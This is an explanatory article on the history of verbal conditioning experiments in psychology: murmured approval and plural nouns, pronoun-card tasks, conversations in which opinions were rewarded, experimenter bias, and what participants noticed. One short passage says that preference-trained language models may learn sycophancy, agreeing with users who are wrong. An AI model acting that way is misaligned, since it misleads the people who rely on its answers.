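# Verbal conditioning of agreement in humans without awareness

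## What is verbal conditioning, and what can a person be unaware of?

Verbal conditioning changes how often a person says a certain kind of thing by following it with approval or some other reward. American psychologists took it up in the 1950s, after Joel Greenspoon reported that students said more plural nouns when an experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after each one. He also reported that the students could not say that this was happening. Other psychologists doubted that people were unaware. They thought those who changed had usually worked out what the experimenter approved of and then supplied it.

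In one verbal conditioning experiment, a psychology student at Harvard sits down in a fellow student's room and describes the task as a study of college vocabulary. The experimenter tells the participant, "Say words. Do not repeat. Do not count. Do not say sentences." The participant says roughly twenty words a minute. For the first hundred words, the experimenter only keeps a tally. For the next three hundred, the experimenter murmurs "mmm-hmmm" or "good" after every plural noun ("shoes" but not "shoe"). The experimenter then stops murmuring while the participant continues.

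Wilson and Verplanck (1956), in *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, ran this procedure with 17 students, although half of their experimenters conspicuously wrote the chosen words down instead of murmuring. Plural nouns are the response class, the set of utterances that earns the reward. The murmur is the reinforcer, an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and the rule linking the two (a murmur after each plural noun) is the contingency. The operant level is how often the response occurs before any reinforcement, measured here over the first hundred words, while the experimenter stayed silent. Plural nouns rose above that level in 13 of 14 students, with a median increase of 95%, while the overall rate of talking stayed about the same. Extinction is the decline of a response once reinforcement stops. The evidence for it was weaker, since plural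 nouns declined in 8 of 11 students, a result expected by chance about one time in ten. Wilson and Verplanck suspected that a hundred words had been too few. In a second experiment they rewarded words about travel or about living things and allowed two hundred words for extinction. The rewarded words then declined in 13 of 16 students.

The operant level matters because an experimenter can't reward a kind of word until the person says one. Wilson and Verplanck also tried to reward adverbs, but nine of the sixteen students said none in the opening stretch.

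A reinforcer is defined by its effect. A friendly murmur is a reinforcer only if it makes some response more frequent, and often it does not. Verplanck (1956), in *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, described a year in which his laboratory class tried to repeat Greenspoon's result. A few students succeeded with some of their participants, and the majority failed with all of them. The successful students seemed, on casual inspection, to be the best-looking and most mature, the people whose reactions others would care about. Verplanck's remedy was to tell participants that they were working for points, that each tap of a pencil on the table meant a point, and that they must write every point down. Failures became much less common, but the reinforcer was now almost impossible to miss, which limits what such experiments can show about people who notice nothing.

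### Why behaviourists cared

That murmur mattered a good deal to behaviourists, who explained conduct by its circumstances and consequences and distrusted explanations in terms of thoughts. Edward Thorndike had shut cats in latched boxes and found that they got out faster with repetition. He concluded that a satisfying outcome makes the act that led to it more likely to recur, and called this the law of effect. Neither Thorndike nor B. F. Skinner, who made the study of reward into a laboratory science with rats and pigeons, thought that the learner had to notice the connection between act and reward, so in their view a reward could strengthen a person's behaviour without the person knowing it.

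Skinner (1957), in *Verbal Behavior*, extended the principle to speech. An operant is a class of behaviour that acts on the world and has consequences, and "Any operant, verbal or otherwise," he wrote, gains strength when reinforcement frequently follows it. He also noted that people sometimes cannot describe their own behaviour "or the variables of which it is a function". He explained this by treating self-description as verbal behaviour, which other people have to teach and which they teach unevenly. Reinforcement may therefore change what a person says without that person being able to report it. Greenspoon discarded the participants who had recognised the rule, a practice that Dixon (1966), in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*, traced to this doctrine, quoting Skinner's remark that "A reinforcing connection need not be obvious to the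 individual reinforced."

Skinner's book contains hardly any experiments on speech. It applies concepts he had developed with animals to language, where they still had to be shown to hold. According to *Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, a retrospect written fifty years after the book appeared, behaviour analysts spent much time and effort showing this, beginning with Greenspoon's work on plural nouns. Greenspoon also had a clinical motive. Behavior Analysis History's *Greenspoon, Joel* records that, as a graduate student at Indiana University while Skinner chaired the department, he challenged Carl Rogers's "non-directive" therapy by arguing that the therapist's "um-hmm" was in fact reinforcing what the client did.

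### Five things a person may fail to notice

The phrase "without awareness" covers at least five kinds of unawareness. A speaker may be unaware of the reinforcer, the change in their own speech, the contingency, their own intention to comply, or the fact that an experiment is under way. A speaker can miss one of these and still notice another, and much of the later dispute depends on which of them a particular psychologist meant.

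Most of Wilson and Verplanck's students noticed the reinforcer. When the experimenter asked them at the end to tell all they could about the session, 12 of 14 mentioned it in the first experiment and 13 of 15 in the second. But some students whose speech had changed mentioned neither the murmur nor any shift in what they said. Even these students knew they were in a study, because the experimenter had told them at the start.

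Noticing a change in one's own speech is separate from knowing which words earn points. In one of Verplanck's conversations, the experimenter tapped a pencil to give a point whenever the participant used words that referred to immediate family, and the talk drifted toward that subject. Then the participant broke off and said, "You've got me talking about my family, and it's none of your business." This person had noticed the change and held the experimenter responsible for it, but had not said which words were earning points. People can also notice the points without noticing the change in their behavior. Verplanck wrote that movements people already make now and then, such as turning the head or touching the nose, are easy to condition without awareness, although his standard instructions had participants write down every point they earned.

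Most psychologists in this field have used "awareness" to mean knowledge of the contingency, which is hard to score. Of the 13 students who noticed the reinforcer in the second experiment, ten could not correctly name the kind of word that brought it, but five of those ten named something close. One answered "geographic locations" when the response class was travel words, and another answered "biological terms" when it was living things. A student who believes that the experimenter likes place names, and keeps saying them, will get many murmurs for travel words. Psychologists call such a belief a correlated hypothesis because it is wrong about what the experimenter approves but still leads the person to give more of the approved response. If students count as aware when they can state a rule close enough to produce the same behaviour, only five of the thirteen clearly lacked awareness. If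 they must state the exact rule, ten did.

A person can also know the contingency without wishing to act on it, so the intention to comply must be considered separately. In the scheme Dixon describes, the psychologist Don Dulany distinguished a person's belief about what brings the reinforcer, their belief about what the experimenter wants them to say, and their behavioural intention, which is their stated aim to give a certain kind of response. Some of Wilson and Verplanck's students openly reported such an aim. One commented, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." This student was fully aware of the intention but knew the rule only approximately. In everyday life, a person may instead know the rule but be unaware of the intention. For example, a dinner guest may see that the host laughs at stories about the neighbours and tell more and more of them as the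 evening goes on, yet sincerely deny having set out to please.

In Wilson and Verplanck's first study, no participant described the experiment as one in conditioning. The students who doubted the story about vocabulary made guesses like "You were trying to find out how I thought." Yet six of them had correctly reported the response class, so they knew the rule but not its purpose. People who know the purpose can still be conditioned. Many of Verplanck's participants had only just finished serving as experimenters, and they were conditioned in the usual way. A little knowledge occasionally spoiled a session, when a participant tried to work out how one was "supposed to behave" and gave so many different responses that the experimenter could hardly pick out the right one.

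All of this evidence comes from what people said, with or without being asked. Verplanck told his student experimenters to divide participants into four groups. They recorded any remarks the first group volunteered, questioned the second at the end, told the third to announce any idea about the points as soon as it occurred to them, and gave the fourth the rule in advance. The same people can be expected to show different amounts of "awareness" under these different procedures. A participant who says nothing may have noticed the rule but seen no reason to mention it, and one who answers correctly at the end may have worked out the rule only on hearing the question. In one of Verplanck's records, a participant who was earning points for folding the hands stated the rule only after the response had reached its highest rate. This suggests that the participant learned the response before recognizing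 the rule, though they may have had the idea for some time before putting it into words.

### Three things called agreement

Plural nouns are a convenient response class because few people have feelings about them. Opinions are more interesting to study, but the word "agreement" is confusing here because it can refer to the reward, the behaviour or the outcome.

If an experimenter says "you're right" whenever a person offers any opinion, agreement is the reinforcer and the response class is statements of opinion. If the procedure works, the person will state more opinions, but there is no reason to expect the opinions themselves to change. If the experimenter instead makes a series of claims and smiles whenever the person assents, agreement is the response being reinforced. Success then means that the person assents more often, even to claims that contradict one another. In a third procedure,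 the experimenter expresses no view and approves only of remarks on one side of a question, such as those in favour of capital punishment. The person should then make more remarks on that side, but may do so without ever agreeing with anyone.

Results for one of these procedures do not necessarily apply to the others. Verplanck found that he could get a participant to discuss literary figures at length by rewarding sentences that named an author. This shows control over the topic of conversation, but it does not show what the participant thought of the authors.

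Opinions raise a further difficulty, which Skinner saw when he discussed Greenspoon's experiment. A nod may strengthen a way of talking, but it may also signal what the listener likes, so that the speaker falls back on habits formed long ago with other listeners. Skinner found the signal a more plausible explanation when a single nod was enough to produce the effect. He rejected it for plural nouns because people are unlikely to have learned earlier which listeners reward plurals. That argument is much weaker for politics or religion, because almost everyone has met listeners who welcome only one side. A quick shift toward the approved side might show only that the speaker has recognised what kind of listener this is.

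A change in what people say also does not establish a change in what they believe. Skinner thought that approval regularly makes speech less faithful to the facts. His example was a troubadour who begins by singing about real exploits, repeats and exaggerates the parts that please the audience, and ends up describing battles that never happened. Skinner could describe this change without mentioning the troubadour's beliefs, but a psychologist who wants to know whether approval has altered an opinion has to ask what the person believes, preferably after the approving listener has left.

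The same question now applies to language models, because developers train them to give more of the answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. A model may therefore learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy.

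## Did a murmur of approval change which words people said?

Greenspoon ran his experiment as a doctoral student at Indiana University, described it briefly in print in 1950, and gave the full account in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses* (1955). He had trained as a clinical psychologist, according to *Joel Greenspoon 1920–2004*, a tribute from the Texas association of behaviour analysts. He had set out to challenge Carl Rogers's non-directive therapists, who avoided giving advice and let the client choose the subject. But a therapist who says "um-hmm" after remarks about feelings, and nothing after remarks about the weather, may get more remarks about feelings and mistake the increase for the client's own progress.

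A therapy session is a poor place to test this because clients have their own reasons for what they say about themselves. People also have their own reasons for the opinions that later experimenters tried to shift. But hardly anyone has a reason to say more plural nouns, so if these became more frequent when a murmur followed them, the murmur would be the obvious explanation. *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (Maxwell, 1970) reviews this literature and describes a more basic aim that Greenspoon also had. Psychologists had studied reward mostly in animals and had identified very few events that reinforce human behaviour.

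An experiment on lists of words could show that such steering was possible, but not that therapists did it. Later work by Charles Truax, cited in *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions* (Kennedy, 1967), showed that Rogers himself selectively reinforced what clients said when it moved in directions his theory counted as progress.

### Two sounds and two kinds of word

According to Maxwell, Greenspoon tested 75 students from elementary psychology and speech classes in fifty-minute sessions. *Yoked Control Versus Random Reinforcement* (Hoover and Deitchman, 1972) reprints Greenspoon's instructions. He asked each student to "say all the words that you can think of", one word at a time, without using sentences or phrases or counting, until he said stop.

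One group of students heard "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun they said, and another heard "huh-uh", a mild sign of disapproval. Two more groups heard one sound or the other after every word that was not a plural noun, and a control group heard neither. Greenspoon later stopped making the sounds to see whether any effect faded, then asked each student four questions. Ten students could connect the sound with the kind of word it followed. He left them out of the analysis, so his results describe the other 65.

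"Mmm-hmm" made plural nouns more frequent and "huh-uh" made them less frequent, as one would expect of approval and disapproval. But all other words became more frequent when either sound followed them. Greenspoon concluded that whether a sound works as a reinforcer depends partly on the response it follows. A simpler explanation may be that students in these last two groups talked more because they took either sound only as a sign that someone was listening. Most of the words people say are not plural nouns, so these students heard a sound after nearly everything they said.

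More talk is a problem for the main result too. Greenspoon's sessions had a fixed length, so a student who spoke faster would say more words of almost every kind, including plural nouns. Faster talk can't explain why "huh-uh" reduced plural nouns, but it could account for part of the rise under "mmm-hmm". Hoover and Deitchman list poor control over the total amount of talk among the standing problems of this research. Wilson and Verplanck, however, found that the rate of talking stayed about the same, so their students were choosing different words rather than just saying more.

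The size of Greenspoon's effect is harder to establish than its direction. EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, an unsigned encyclopedia entry, says that students who heard "mmm-hmm" gave more than twice as many plural nouns, while the control group did not change. But Maxwell reports that Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike, who examined the published data in 1962, noticed that the average number of plural nouns fell over time in both the reinforced and control groups.

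### What a control group has to rule out

That shared decline led Spielberger and DeNike to question Greenspoon's comparison of the groups. Using analysis of variance, he had reported a main effect of groups, meaning that the groups differed on average over the whole session. He had not reported an interaction between groups and time, which would have meant that the difference between them grew as the murmurs accumulated. People differ in how many plural nouns they say unprompted, so if the reinforced group happened to contain more students who favoured plurals, it would have said more of them with or without a murmur.

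The murmur could still have had an effect, since one that was complete within the first few minutes would leave much the same pattern. To tell an early effect from no effect, an experimenter has to know each student's operant level. Spielberger and DeNike repeated the experiment with 32 male undergraduates and matched the reinforced and control students on that level. After they set aside the students who had formed partly correct ideas about the rule, the remaining students who had heard the murmur did not differ significantly from the controls.

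Unequal operant levels could also make a murmur seem to affect two groups differently when it worked equally well on both. Greenspoon, and later Joseph Matarazzo and his colleagues, suspected that people who already use a kind of word frequently have less room to use it more. Kennedy points out that this would produce a negative correlation between how often people use such words at the start and how much they appear to learn.

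Wilson and Verplanck avoided the problem of mismatched groups by comparing students with themselves. Their first experiment ran to 800 words, so the experimenter could reward plural nouns in one stretch of 300 and adverbs in another. Plural nouns rose in all seven students who heard "mmm-hmmm" or "good", and in six of the seven who saw the experimenter write the chosen words down. Individual increases ranged from 6% to 2,800%. The largest figures exaggerate the change, because a student who says one plural noun in the opening stretch and then says them at a modest rate will show an enormous percentage gain. Adverbs rose in six of the seven students who had said any to begin with.

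Comparing students only with themselves can't rule out that their words would have changed anyway. Someone who starts by naming single objects in the room may move on to vegetables and animals, and plurals may come more easily there. The second experiment in *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, which ran to 600 words, largely answers this objection. Half the experimenters rewarded words about travel and half rewarded words about living things, but they all counted both. The rewarded class rose in 14 of 16 students, with a median increase of 175%, while the other class did not change significantly. Both sets of students heard the same approving sounds over the same stretch of the session, so neither time nor the pleasantness of approval can explain why one set said more about travel and the other more about living things. Of the comparisons in these early experiments,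 this one is the most persuasive evidence that approval changed which words people said.

An experimenter interested in only one response class can't use this design, but the control group still needs to hear approval. If reinforced students hear dozens of friendly murmurs while the controls hear nothing, the murmurs could change what people say by relaxing or encouraging them, regardless of which words they follow. Experimenters usually dealt with this by murmuring to the controls too, but at random.

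Morton Harmatz and Paul Lapuc argued in 1968 that random murmurs were a flawed control because their number and timing could differ markedly from those the reinforced participants received. A person who begins to favour the rewarded class of words will hear few murmurs at first and many later, whereas random murmurs arrive at much the same rate throughout. Harmatz and Lapuc proposed a yoked control instead, in which each control participant is paired with a reinforced participant. If the reinforced participant earned approval after a certain number of minutes, the control participant received it for the next response after the same interval.

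Hoover and Deitchman saw that this did not quite reproduce the schedule, because the experimenter still had to wait for the control participant to say something. They matched by word number instead. If the experimenter had murmured after the partner's thirtieth word, the control participant also heard a murmur after her thirtieth word, whatever it was. They used words beginning with a vowel as the response class, so they didn't have to decide what counted as a plural noun. They assigned twelve female undergraduates at the University of Akron to three groups of four. One group heard "mmm-hmm" after words beginning with a vowel, the second was yoked to the first, and the third heard the same number of murmurs at random. Each woman said a hundred words and heard murmurs only during the middle seventy.

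Over the last fifteen words, after the murmurs had stopped, the reinforced group said a median of 2.5 words beginning with a vowel, compared with 1.16 in both control groups. The reinforced group differed significantly from each control group, and the two control groups did not differ from each other. Hoover and Deitchman took this to suggest that yoking may have no advantage over random murmurs, but with four people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the two kinds of control. The comparison with the reinforced group is more useful because it suggests that a murmur has to follow a particular kind of word to make that kind more common. However, the difference was little more than one word in fifteen among a dozen people, and the overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

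### When the murmur did not work

Wilson and Verplanck concluded that "the Greenspoon effect is easily reproduced", which is odd because most of the students in one of Verplanck's own laboratory classes had failed to reproduce it. Published studies supported their conclusion for a time. All seven of the plural-noun studies in Leonard Krasner's 1958 review of the field had found conditioning. But failures like those in Verplanck's class are seldom published, so a review of published work tends to miss them.

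Matarazzo, George Saslow and Nelson Pareis did publish a clear failure in 1960. Maxwell recounts that they tested eighty people aged eighteen to forty-seven and rewarded some of them with "good" for plural nouns. Plural nouns did not increase, but words that referred to people, such as "neighbor" or "plumber", increased readily with the same reward. The experimenters wondered whether "good" was the wrong reinforcer for plural nouns, because the earlier successes had used murmurs, lights and buzzers. That explanation fits poorly with Wilson and Verplanck's results, since some of their experimenters had also used "good". Matarazzo and his colleagues also suggested that the two classes differ in difficulty. It is easier to see what a mother, a friend and an architect have in common than what books, apples, cars and shoes do.

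In 1956, George Mandler and William Kaplan found another possible reason for failure. They gave almost the same instructions as Greenspoon and murmured after plural nouns, but the murmur had little effect on average. They then asked participants what they had taken the sound to mean. Those who thought it meant they were on the right track had said more plural nouns, while those who thought it meant they were saying the wrong kind of word had said fewer, so the two changes largely cancelled out.

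Mandler and Kaplan divided their participants only after the overall result had disappointed them, and a division made at that stage can produce patterns by chance. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple account of reinforcement, on which the murmur strengthens whatever it follows. The participants heard the same sound after the same kind of word, but their responses depended on how they understood it. The result is equally hard to reconcile with the view that they had worked out the rule. Most of them had some theory about how their words were connected with the experimenter's behaviour, but none could state the actual rule.

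### What the students noticed

If ten of Greenspoon's 75 students recognised the rule, the share was about 13%, and somewhat higher among those who heard a sound, since the 75 included the control group. Wilson and Verplanck's students noticed much more. In the first experiment, 12 of 14 students mentioned the reinforcer. Of those 12, six correctly named a rewarded class, two named part of it or something related, and four did not identify it. One student said that "for a while you liked nouns", and that the experimenter had later stopped caring which words came. Another noticed the connection but thought it was bad when the experimenter wrote a word down, and still said more plural nouns.

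Slightly more than half of the students in each experiment had a workable idea of what the experimenter wanted. Eight of 14 in the first experiment and eight of 15 in the second named the class of words or something close to it. The students in the second experiment seem much less aware only if near misses are excluded, because just three of the 15 correctly named the class of travel words or living things.

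The contrast with Greenspoon has several possible explanations. Wilson and Verplanck's participants were fellow students of the experimenters, who were studying psychology. The visible note-taking in their first study can't have mattered much to whether people noticed a reward, since six of seven students reported it and six of seven reported the spoken approval. The questioning also differed, but an open invitation to talk about the session, which Wilson and Verplanck used, should if anything bring out fewer reports than a set of questions like Greenspoon's, so leading questions probably don't explain their high count.

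The two studies also handled aware participants differently. Greenspoon removed them, which was reasonable if his four questions caught everyone who had a useful idea of the rule. If they did not, some of the remaining 65 may have been acting on a hypothesis correlated with the rule, as Dulany later argued of people who thought they should stay within one category of words. Wilson and Verplanck kept everyone and compared those who could report the reinforcer or the rewarded class with those who could not. They saw "no striking difference" in behaviour between the groups. That favours the behaviourist view, because students who know what the experimenter wants should be able to produce more of it. But Wilson and Verplanck gave no figures for this comparison, and with only 14 or 15 students split between the groups, they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the aware ones.

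### A pronoun on every card

Charles Taffel introduced a different task in 1955, and many later experimenters preferred it. He showed hospital patients eighty cards, one at a time. Each card had a verb and the pronouns "I", "we", "you", "he", "she" and "they". The patient had to make up a sentence that used the verb and began with one of the pronouns. In one group, the experimenter said "good" whenever the sentence began with "I" or "we". A second group saw a light flash after those sentences, and a third received no response.

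Maxwell reports that "good" made the two pronouns more frequent and that the light did not. The ninety patients had neurotic or psychotic disorders, and Taffel wanted to know whether anxious people were easier to condition, as earlier work on eyelid reflexes had suggested. He found a relation between patients' scores on an anxiety questionnaire and the amount of conditioning. In a short interview at the end, none of the patients appeared to know the rule or the purpose of the experiment.

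The task solves several problems with free word lists. Each card produces exactly one sentence, so a patient can't raise the score by talking faster. The rewarded words are always available, so the experimenter need not worry that a participant will never say one, as happened with Wilson and Verplanck's adverbs. Scoring is simple because no one has to decide whether a word is a plural noun.

The same features make the rule easier to discover. Someone listing words for Greenspoon could vary them by meaning, sound, length or grammar, and had to guess which of these mattered. With Taffel's cards, the verb changes on each trial but the six pronouns stay the same, so the participant's most obvious decision is which pronoun to choose. Two of the six are followed by "good" every time. A person who hears nothing after "he" and then "good" after "I" has a clue to the rule and can test it on the next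 card. Dixon adds that the pause between cards gives people time to work out the rule.

It is surprising, then, that Taffel found no one who had worked out the rule. Bertram Cohen's team used a similar task with general medical patients and also reported conditioning without awareness. Brief questioning may partly explain this, since a patient who has noticed that saying "I" earns approval may not mention it when asked about the experiment in general terms. By the mid-1960s, Dixon could report that experimenters using Taffel's task were finding a close relation between learning and knowing the rule.

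## Can approval change the opinions people voice?

In 1955, *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* described an experiment in which Verplanck wanted to find out whether people state more opinions when a listener agrees with each one. The speakers talked about whatever they liked and, unlike the students who listed nouns and the patients who made up sentences, did not know they were being studied.

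### Seventeen students and their friends

Verplanck had the twenty students in his course on the psychology of learning run the experiment. All of them had already practised conditioning on rats and on one another. Seventeen succeeded, holding 24 conversations in total, mostly with friends and roommates but also with a date, an uncle and a stranger. Most of the conversations took place in student rooms. The rest were in restaurants, private homes, a lounge and a hospital ward, or over the telephone. The topics included vacations, Liberace, Marxism, architecture and man's need for religion.

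Each conversation ran for at least half an hour, in three periods of ten minutes. In the first period the student only counted opinions, to establish the partner's baseline rate (the operant level), and asked "What did you say?" if the partner began to run out of things to say. In the second period the student responded to every opinion, either by agreeing with it ("You're right," "That's so," or a nod and a smile) or by repeating it in other words. In the third period the student either disagreed with every opinion or gave no response to anything. The students contributed nothing of their own, and they disguised their tallies as doodles or as marks in the margin of a book. To make the counting possible, Verplanck defined an opinion as any statement that began with "I think," "I believe," "It seems to me," "I feel" or something similar.

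For the seventeen partners who went through the periods in this order, the median share of statements that were opinions rose from 0.320 to 0.558 in the second period and fell back to 0.333 in the third. The other seven partners, a control for the passage of time, heard agreement first, then ten minutes of silence, then agreement again, and their medians were 0.574, 0.302 and 0.603. The two groups moved in opposite directions, which would not have happened if conversations just became more opinionated over time.

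For all 24 partners, opinions made up a larger share of statements when the student responded to them than in the preceding period without responses. If the responses had made no difference, the chance of all 24 shares rising would have been about one in 17 million. The share fell for 21 of the 24 once the responses stopped. The partners' overall rate of making statements did not change significantly, so they were not just talking more.

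In the study, agreement was the reward for voicing any opinion, so the results don't show anyone coming to agree with anyone else. They may not even show that people became more opinionated. Statements were counted as opinions by their opening phrase, so a partner could have raised the score just by starting to say "I think it's going to rain" instead of "It's going to rain."

It is also unclear whether agreement was needed. When the student only paraphrased a partner's opinions, the partner's share of opinions roughly doubled (the median was 2.02 times the operant level, compared with 1.76 for agreement). The effect of paraphrase varied much more from person to person, from almost nothing to an elevenfold increase. Paraphrasing an opinion is not the same as endorsing it, so these partners may have been responding to a sign that somebody was listening. Later interview studies do not settle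 the point. Kennedy cites one by Michael Merbaum in which restating people's remarks made them talk more about their feelings, while "mm-hmm" and "good" had no significant effect. He also cites one by Henry Adams and a colleague in which people referred to themselves less after restatement and more after small encouraging noises.

### What the partners noticed

Verplanck wrote that no partner ever gave any evidence of knowing that the conversation was an experiment or that anything was peculiar about it. But nobody questioned the partners afterwards, so the claim rests on what they happened to volunteer. The students were also told to end the experiment if a partner seemed suspicious. They rarely had to, but the rule would have excluded a partner who saw through the procedure from the results.

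Several partners did notice when the agreement stopped. Some became angry in the third period and accused the student of being disagreeable or losing interest. One member of the control group gave the student "queer, searching glances" when the agreement resumed after ten minutes of silence. These people had noticed the reinforcer, or at least its absence, but nothing shows whether they connected it with their opinions.

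Verplanck also reported that after he described the experiment to someone in casual conversation, that person tried it on him. He said he showed the effect and was quite unaware of it at the time. Since he knew the rule well, his case suggests that a person can know a contingency in general and still miss it while it is operating. However, this is a single anecdote, and Verplanck had a theory to defend.

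### The people who kept the tallies

Seventeen students collected all of the study's data. Each held a conversation while deciding which statements were opinions and rewarding and counting those opinions. The students knew what result the professor expected, and only one used a tape recorder.

In the same paper, Verplanck considered whether the students might have made up their data. He wrote that this possibility "can be rejected without hesitation", because of their previous work in the course and because the data were internally consistent. The second reason is weak, because seventeen people who had all learned in class that reward makes behaviour rise and that its withdrawal makes behaviour fall would invent consistent data too. He also considered whether suggestion could have altered what the students heard, so that they honestly noticed more opinions when they expected more. He doubted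 it, partly because some of the students had been frankly sceptical beforehand. He proposed that someone repeat the experiment and record both speakers. But he thought that nobody could have carried out such an experiment from scratch in a laboratory equipped for recording, so he had sent students out to talk to their friends.

Verplanck's paper contains some evidence that the counts depended on which student was counting. When the same student tested two partners, the two reported rates of speaking tended to be alike, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This would not matter much if each student had kept to one standard throughout a conversation, because the comparison is between periods, but moving from one period to the next may have changed the standard. Verplanck observed that while the student was agreeing, each stretch of the partner's speech ended where the student broke in, whereas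 in the first period the student had to judge silently where one statement stopped and the next began. The overall number of statements per minute stayed about the same, so the change in method can't have been drastic, but it happened at the same time as the change in treatment.

In 1961, Nathan Azrin, William Holz, Roger Ulrich and Israel Goldiamond published several attempts to repeat the experiment. Kennedy recounts that they first had nineteen student experimenters copy the original procedure, but only two managed to follow it. There were signs that some students had invented part or all of their data. The team then used four experienced experimenters, none of whom could complete a session. When the experimenters did not react to what their partners said, all twelve partners walked out within ten minutes.

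Ulrich tried again in 1962 with 151 student experimenters. About one in five kept to the procedure and finished, and the completed conversations showed no significant conditioning or extinction. Thompson (1973), in *Shaping Appropriate Verbal Responses in a Social Situation*, adds that most of the conversation partners left when the experimenter did nothing but agree with their opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement is a reward, because a reward should encourage people to stay, and these people apparently found it unpleasant enough to leave when someone only agreed with them.

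None of this proves that Verplanck's students cheated. They had more training than many student experimenters, and their partners were mostly friends, who may put up with more. Seven of their 24 partners also stopped talking or left before the third period ended, as Azrin's did. But if both classes were doing the same thing, it is hard to see why 17 of 20 students succeeded in one and only two of 19 in the other. According to Thompson, Holz and Azrin later argued that recording, rewarding and managing one's own side of the conversation are too much for one person. The most charitable reading is that Verplanck's students kept the conversation going through small, unreported departures from the procedure, such as adding a remark or asking a question. In that case their partners may really have voiced more opinions, but no one can say why.

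A researcher's hopes can bias results in several ways, which call for different remedies. *Artifacts in Behavioral Research* distinguishes observer bias, where the researcher misjudges or misrecords events, from intentional bias, where the researcher fabricates results. Neither affects the participant's behaviour, whereas in experimenter expectancy bias the researcher unintentionally treats participants in a way that makes the hypothesis come true.

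The same book describes a study by the survey researcher Herbert Hyman and his associates that bears on the charge of invention. They hired fifteen interviewers and, without telling them, included some respondents who were playing a part. Hidden recordings showed what was actually said. One planted respondent was a "hostile bigot" who was suspicious and unpleasant and tried not to commit himself. Four of the interviewers made up much of what they reported about him. The interviewers cheated less with a more courteous respondent who qualified every answer, though the same four still cheated more than the others. A student experimenter whose partner is angry and looking for an excuse to leave is in much the same position as those interviewers.

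### Experimenters who expected success

Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, spent years showing that experimenters tend to get the results they expect. Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966), in *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, tested whether this happens in verbal conditioning. Nineteen male graduate students in engineering and applied physics gave Taffel's sentence task to 60 women from a Boston secretarial school. After the first twenty sentences, the students said "good" whenever a sentence began with "I" or "we". Each woman wrote her sentence down before reading it aloud, which left the experimenter little room to mishear or misrecord it.

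Half the experimenters read in written instructions on their desks that their participants would condition well, and the other half read that theirs would condition badly. Half the experimenters also read that people who condition easily are quick learners, while the rest read that such people are "like putty in the hands of advertisers and salesmen". The experimenters believed that their participants had been matched to them in personality, so they had reason to take these descriptions personally.

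Experimenters' expectations alone made no reliable difference. The women's use of "I" or "we" rose more when the experimenters' expectations matched their wishes, a significant interaction (p = 0.006) that surprised the researchers. From the first twenty sentences to the last twenty, it rose by 3.0 uses where the experimenters both expected and wanted conditioning, and by 3.1 where they neither expected nor wanted it. It rose by 1.3 where they wanted conditioning without expecting it, and by 0.8 where they expected it without wanting it.

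They offered a possible explanation. Experimenters had in effect received a compliment if they expected conditioning and had read that it went with cleverness, or if they expected no conditioning and had read that it went with gullibility. The others had learned that they were probably dull or easily led, and may have been too deflated to say "good" as if they meant it. The women tended to rate these men as less expressive in tone of voice, though the difference fell short of significance (p = 0.08). The explanation is a conjecture, because it came after the result and the study had only nineteen experimenters, but it fits a broader pattern. Thompson mentions a study by Frederick Kanfer in which one of the largest differences was between experimenters, despite precautions to limit how much they interacted with the participants.

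The experiment found no evidence that a student who expects a rise in opinions can cause one in the other person merely by expecting it, which makes one objection to Verplanck's study less likely. Other objections remain. For example, because the women wrote their answers down, the experiment did not test whether a student who expects a rise will miscount.

The study also suggests that the experimenter can affect how many people appear to be aware. After each session the women filled in two questionnaires, the first only about the purpose of the experiment and the second with more leading questions. Judged by the second, 17% were clearly aware of the rule, 8% vaguely aware and 75% clearly unaware. The rate of clear awareness was 7% where the experimenter had expected conditioning and 25% where he had not, a difference that approached significance only when the researchers left out the unaware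 majority. Women who scored high on a questionnaire about the need for social approval were less likely to report the rule (r = −0.30), although they were conditioned about as much as the others. Rosenthal and colleagues thought these women might have realised that it was polite to tell a psychologist they had not seen through his experiment.

### Approval for one side of an issue

In 1956, Donald Hildum and Roger Brown tested whether interviewers could bias a survey by the small noises they make after each answer. In telephone interviews about an educational philosophy, the interviewers approved of only one side, since approving of both could not show that approval moves opinions in a particular direction. According to Kennedy's summary, "good" significantly increased favourable attitudes, while "mm-hmm" had no effect.

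Over the telephone, the interviewer could not show approval through smiles, nods or posture, only by voice. Hildum and Brown took care to control the voice too. According to Thompson, the interviewer was a trained linguist who kept the same intonation when reading the questions and when responding. Intonation matters more for "mm-hmm" than for "good", because a rising "mm-hmm" can mean "go on" and a flat one can mean "if you say so". With intonation held constant, the "mm-hmm" that Greenspoon had relied on had no effect on opinions.

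The obvious explanation is that "good" judges an answer, while "mm-hmm" only acknowledges it. The sound's meaning seems to have mattered, as it did for Mandler and Kaplan's participants. A behaviourist can reply that "good" is stronger because it has a longer history of accompanying real rewards. But then "good" should be stronger in other tasks too, and Kennedy found no consistent ranking of reinforcers across the literature. In one study he reviewed, neither "good" nor "mm-hmm" increased the use of "I" and "we".

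Other experimenters reported similar shifts. Paul Ekman changed what people said about capital punishment, using both spoken and unspoken approval. Others got people to say more favourable things about medical science or about themselves, though in one study of self-description this worked only for a group who started out moderately dissatisfied with themselves. But Maurice Sullivan and Allen Calvin could not modify opinions in 1959, and neither could Ulrich. The successful studies used different topics, rewards and settings, so it is difficult to say what distinguishes them from the failures.

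Even the successful experiments may have changed only what people said, not what they believed. Chester Insko addressed this in 1965 by having interviewers telephone students in Hawaii about a proposal for a springtime Aloha Week, a festival normally held in the autumn. The interviewers said "good" after favourable answers for half the students and after unfavourable answers for the other half. About a week later, the students answered a questionnaire on local issues that included a question about the festival. Those who had heard "good" after favourable answers still gave more favourable answers than the others.

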